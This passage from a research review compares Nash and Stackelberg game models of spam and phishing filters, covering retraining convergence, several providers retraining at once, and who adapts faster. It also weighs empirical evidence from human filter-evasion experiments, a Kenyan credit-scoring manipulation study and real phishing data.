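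Convergence can also take too long to be useful. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated people who change their behaviour to get a better score from a linear rule, with parameters chosen to show how standard methods can fail. Ordinary least squares had a squared error of 0.27 while nobody manipulated, and 3,961 once people responded. Retraining on the data from all earlier rounds brought the error down to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4. After 1,000 rounds it was 1.96, close to the 1.94 of a rule that anticipated the response from the start. Retraining on only the latest round, the procedure Perdomo and colleagues analyse, never converged.

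The rule that anticipated people's responses needed an estimate of their manipulation costs. When Björkegren and colleagues gave it costs twice as high as they should have been and left out the links between behaviours, its error rose to 10.8, higher than the error after two rounds of retraining. A provider that can't estimate $\rho_G$ faces the same problem, but can retrain without an estimate.

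Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for finite samples is less encouraging for email, because the number of messages it requires per round grows exponentially with the number of features. Fewer might be enough, but with hundreds of thousands of word features, the theorem gives a provider no practical guarantee.

### Several providers retraining at once

Spammers respond to many filters. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to $m$ learners whose data depend on everyone's models. In the usual case, where each learner's loss depends directly only on its own model, joint retraining converges to a unique stable point if

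$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_j\beta_j}{\gamma_j}\right)^2<1,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ measures how strongly learner $j$'s data respond to all the models together. Each provider can retrain on its own mail without seeing the others' filters.

The effect of adding providers depends on how spammers respond. If $\varepsilon_j$ stays the same as the number of providers grows, five identical providers need the ratio $\varepsilon_j\beta_j/\gamma_j$ to be below 0.45 instead of below 1. But if spammers respond to the average of the five filters, each provider has less influence, and the condition is the same as for a single provider. (This comparison is a new calculation.)

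Narang and colleagues use "Nash equilibrium" for an equilibrium among learners, not between a learner and an adversary as in a Nash prediction game. Each learner takes into account how the population will respond to its own model, so it is a Stackelberg leader towards the population, as in the game that Tong and colleagues studied. Their stable point corresponds to the equilibrium of a Nash prediction game. They don't model the population's choices directly, and they leave the combined game between learners and strategic users to later work.

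### Who adapts faster

So far, each side has responded only to the other's latest move. But a spammer who has watched a filter change every few hours may start to plan for those changes. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the slower player then becomes the leader, whether it is the learner or the adversary.

Their example is a provider that retrains its filter every couple of hours while spammers change their mail once a week. The clicks a spammer gets during the week depend mostly on the filters trained after the mail changed, not on the one the spammer saw beforehand. A rational spammer therefore picks the mail that does best after retraining. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find their best reply to it, and the provider should plan for that reply.

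In the one-message game, these cases lead to different filters:

| How the players adapt | Where play settles | Learner's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond to the other's latest move | Nash equilibrium | 0.502 |
| The provider changes slowly and plans for the sender's response | Stackelberg, learner leads | 0.436 |
| The sender changes slowly and plans for retraining | Stackelberg, sender leads | 0.493 |

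The theorem assumes that evaders are no-regret learners, meaning that over time their average result is about as good as if they had always made the best single choice. It also assumes that the faster side updates many times for each update by the slower side. When both sides change at about the same rate, the theorem doesn't determine which side leads.

Zrnic and colleagues also found that both sides can prefer the evaders to lead. In their linear regression example, evaders can shift their features by up to a distance $B$ to raise their predicted outcome. If the true coefficients have length 1 and $B=2$, manipulation adds 0.40 to the learner's loss when the learner leads and 0.25 when the evaders lead. The evaders' average gain in predicted outcome is 0.40 when the learner leads and 0.50 when they lead. When they lead, they limit their manipulation because the learner would respond to more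 of it by shrinking its weights. In the one-message game, by contrast, both players do better when the learner leads. Whether fast retraining is a good policy therefore depends on the game.

Zrnic and colleagues ran their simulations for 50,000 rounds with one or two features. If spammers changed templates once a week, that many rounds would take more than 900 years, although play may get close to its limit much sooner. They also assume that the provider can tell how quickly evaders adapt. They suggest estimating this from how fast the data shift, but data also shift for reasons unrelated to the filter.

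### The 2011 comparison on email

Brückner and Scheffer compared the two kinds of filter directly in 2011. They used the four email collections described earlier, and each pair of methods again met 80 times. The table gives significant wins and losses in F-measure:

| Filter | Against Nash | Against logistic regression | Against SVM | Against Invar-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic sender | 16:14 | 57:5 | 69:6 | 30:18 |
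| Stackelberg, linear sender | 17:33 | 48:6 | 54:6 | 23:20 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case sender | 2:57 | 29:0 | 50:8 | 10:39 |
| Nash, 2009 version | – | 72:0 | 72:0 | 40:6 |

The logistic Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter 16 times and lost 14 times, with no significant difference in the other 50 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, so this is effectively a tie. Brückner and Scheffer note that the logistic Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against every other method. But the Nash filter had the better record against all three methods that weren't game models of this kind.

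The comparison used the 2009 version of the Nash filter, so it doesn't cover the filters that Brückner and colleagues developed in 2012. The sender's loss function mattered more than the order of moves. The Stackelberg filter tied with the Nash filter when the sender's loss was logistic, but did clearly worse when it was linear or worst-case.

Brückner and Scheffer tuned each method by cross-validation within its training sample. The mail in that sample all came from the same early period, so it contained almost no information about how much spammers would change later. A filter that anticipates large changes would gain little in cross-validation, even if those changes were coming.

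### Why old mail can't show who moved first

Even a decisive win for one filter wouldn't have shown which game the senders were playing. In both models, the sender chooses its best reply to a filter. A Stackelberg sender sees the filter first, while a Nash sender has to predict it, but they send the same mail if the prediction is correct.

The learner's choice doesn't show which model fits either. In the one-message game with $\rho_L=1$, a Stackelberg learner chooses a weight of about 0.436 and the sender replies with a message of 1.705. A Nash learner with $\rho_L=1.26$ chooses the same weight and gets the same message. Since researchers tune $\rho_L$ for accuracy, a difference in accuracy between the two learners may reflect how well they tuned it rather than who moved first.

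A better test would be to change the filter without telling anyone. Suppose the provider in the one-message game raises its weight from 0.502 to 0.6. A sender who can't observe the change keeps the feature at 1.651, while one who can observe it cuts the feature to about 1.568. A real provider could make such changes on random dates and record whether and how quickly spam changes afterwards. The random dates would help separate a response from ordinary drift. Old mail can't replace this test, because spammers wrote it for the filters of the time and couldn't respond to the filters researchers later trained on it.

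### People trying to get past a hidden filter

Experiments with people give more direct evidence. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, participants had 20 attempts to get a spam or phishing email past a filter while keeping it close to the original. They couldn't see the filter, which used 500 words as features and was about 91% accurate in cross-validation. After each attempt they learned whether the filter had blocked the message and, if not, their score. They earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

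Participants completed 482 tasks. In the tasks where the filter's verdicts were consistent, it blocked 77% of their attempts. A blocked attempt scored zero, so someone who knew the filter and wanted to maximize the score would never have submitted one. But the share of blocked attempts fell with experience, so participants learned from the feedback. Their behaviour lies between the two models because they began with almost no knowledge of the filter and gained some with each test.

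In the other tasks, Ke and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the filter's verdicts. With this noise, the share of blocked attempts rose to 82%, and average scores fell from 26.9 to 20.3. If the 82% counts verdicts after the reversals, the filter itself must have blocked about 90% of these attempts, so the noise hindered learning more than the raw figures suggest. Each earlier reversal also raised a participant's odds of failing on later attempts by about 50%.

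The noise makes the filter less accurate, which the experiment didn't measure. Reversing a tenth of all verdicts would lower a 91% accurate filter to about 83%, and many of the extra errors would block legitimate messages. But the result shows that poor feedback can protect a filter, an effect that a model with full information can't represent.

Participants also edited the messages differently than the 2012 model assumes. Character substitutions made up more than 45% of their edits, while synonyms made up less than 3%. More than a fifth of the two-character substitutions produced strings that aren't in the dictionary, so many of the misspellings were probably deliberate. A misspelling can stop the filter from recognizing a word that a human reader still understands, but the squared transformation cost treats the change as a deletion.

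The participants weren't spammers, and they faced a filter that never changed and gave instant, free feedback. A professional spammer has more practice and more attempts, but may have less reliable feedback and more to lose. The experiment is good evidence that people learn from probing, but its success rates may not apply to real campaigns.

### What happened when people learned the rule

Björkegren and colleagues ran a larger test in Kenya with 1,557 people. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, and they offered money to users whose behavior resembled a certain type of person's. One message promised up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified the user as a high earner. The design imitated lenders that use phone records to decide who gets credit.

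The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In randomly assigned weeks, they paid people to alter one behaviour, such as making more outgoing calls. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, texts were easier than calls, and the average length of a call was easier than the variation in length. The researchers then used these measurements to compute rules that took expected manipulation into account, which makes them Stackelberg rules.

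The researchers then varied how much participants knew about the rule. Disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average, compared with only about 8% for the Stackelberg rules. The Stackelberg rules also classified people more accurately overall.

The 23% drop is evidence against assuming complete information when a rule is secret. A player who could work out the rule from its designer's objective would act the same with or without disclosure, but these participants evidently couldn't or didn't try. Once they knew the rule, they behaved more as the Stackelberg model predicts, though they may have moved only roughly in the expected direction without finding an exact best reply.

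An email provider can't easily copy the method, because Björkegren and colleagues could pay people to reveal their costs, but spammers won't take part in such an experiment. The participants also weren't trying to harm anyone, and each wanted the same kind of reward. The result applies more directly to loan applicants than to criminals.

### What phishers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used the methods researchers study, and found none. Those methods typically follow the gradient of a model's score to find a small change that alters its classification.

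Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing website detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, which analysts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. They examined a small subset of the other pages and published screenshots of 100 that they describe as evasive. These pages used simple tricks that people had known about for decades, and the researchers found no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

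This sample doesn't rule out more sophisticated attackers. It contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confident in the wrong answer. A finished page also doesn't show how the attacker found the right changes. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Attackers who use low-effort tricks aren't necessarily irrational. The same researchers studied a 2021 contest in which teams modified phishing pages to get past hidden detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimization method. An attacker who is paid by the day might prefer the faster approach, even though it uses more queries. The transformation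 cost in a prediction game leaves out the time spent searching for a good change, so a spammer who looks careless in the model may be making a sensible choice.

Real systems can also make probing difficult. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated queries. The detector's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a sender may not know which change caused a verdict, or whether machine learning was involved. Even a determined sender would therefore find it hard to calculate a best reply to the filter.

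*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion. It calls gradient attacks impractical there because outsiders can't see the model and detectors aren't built to answer their queries. It considers blind changes, made without seeing the model or querying it, the most practical attacks. Its argument is mainly about access, and it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients.

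### When the same strategy suits both models

A provider wouldn't need to know the order of moves if its Nash and Stackelberg strategies were the same. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this is often true in security games, where a defender randomly assigns guards to targets and an attacker chooses one target. An attack on a guarded target is better for the defender and worse for the attacker than an attack on the same target unguarded. Real applications include police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on flights.

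If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can then use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Nash equilibria are also interchangeable, so the players can't do badly by picking strategies from different ones, as the provider and the newsletter senders could.

The earlier word game, in which the provider blocks either "refinance" or "remortgage", is a small security game. At the Nash equilibrium, the provider blocks "refinance" with probability 0.6. If it announced its probabilities first, it would still choose 0.6, because this makes the spammer indifferent between the words. (With ties broken in the provider's favour, its expected loss would be 0.4 instead of 0.5.)

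The conditions don't carry over to the 2012 games. A prediction game penalizes the learner for large weights, so stronger protection has a drawback. Higher weights on suspicious words can also block legitimate mail, whereas guarding a target never does any harm in a security game. Senders also change many messages at once, and Korzhyk and colleagues found that when an attacker can hit several targets, the Stackelberg strategy often isn't a Nash strategy. Such cases were extremely rare in their experiments when they dropped only the condition on guards' schedules.

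In the one-message game, the penalty and the sender's gradual response are enough to make the two weights differ (0.502 and 0.436). The weights are equal if the sender has already cut the feature as far as it can, as in the earlier example with a limit on the sender's moves.

When neither the security-game result nor such a limit applies, a provider can allow for both possibilities. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the defender is unsure whether the attacker can observe its strategy. In the one-message game, suppose there is an even chance that the sender sees the filter, and that a sender who doesn't see it correctly anticipates the learner's weight. The learner then chooses a weight of about 0.467, roughly midway between the Nash and Stackelberg weights.

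### Which observations favour each model

The table sets out what a provider might observe and how it bears on the choice of model:

| Observation | Model it favours |
|---|---|
| Evaders can download the filter, or the law requires the provider to disclose its rule | Stackelberg, learner leads |
| Spam changes soon after an unannounced change to the filter | Stackelberg, learner leads |
| Spammers rarely change a template and choose ones that still work after retraining | Stackelberg, sender leads |
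| Senders commit to a campaign before any feedback and can predict how the provider trains | Nash |
| Filter and mail stop changing after repeated rounds of retraining and best replies | Nash, as a resting point |
| Evaders improve with practice, but most of their attempts still fail | Neither; they have partial information |
| Evaders keep using old tricks when better ones are available | Neither, unless search costs explain it |
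| Mail changes in ways unrelated to the filter | Neither; this is drift |

The Kenyan experiment supports the Stackelberg model for rules that people know. None of the studies directly supports the Nash assumption that evaders work out a hidden filter from its owner's objective. The best case for the Nash model is therefore that retraining can lead to the equilibrium without this reasoning, though only if evaders respond smoothly and not too strongly.

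For spam and phishing, the evidence fits an evader who learns a little from feedback and then uses an easy change that works. This evader knows less than the Stackelberg model assumes and has less foresight than the Nash model assumes. Providers that keep records of past attacks could use them to forecast the next easy change, as Rios Insua and colleagues propose, and could make unannounced filter changes to measure how quickly spammers notice.
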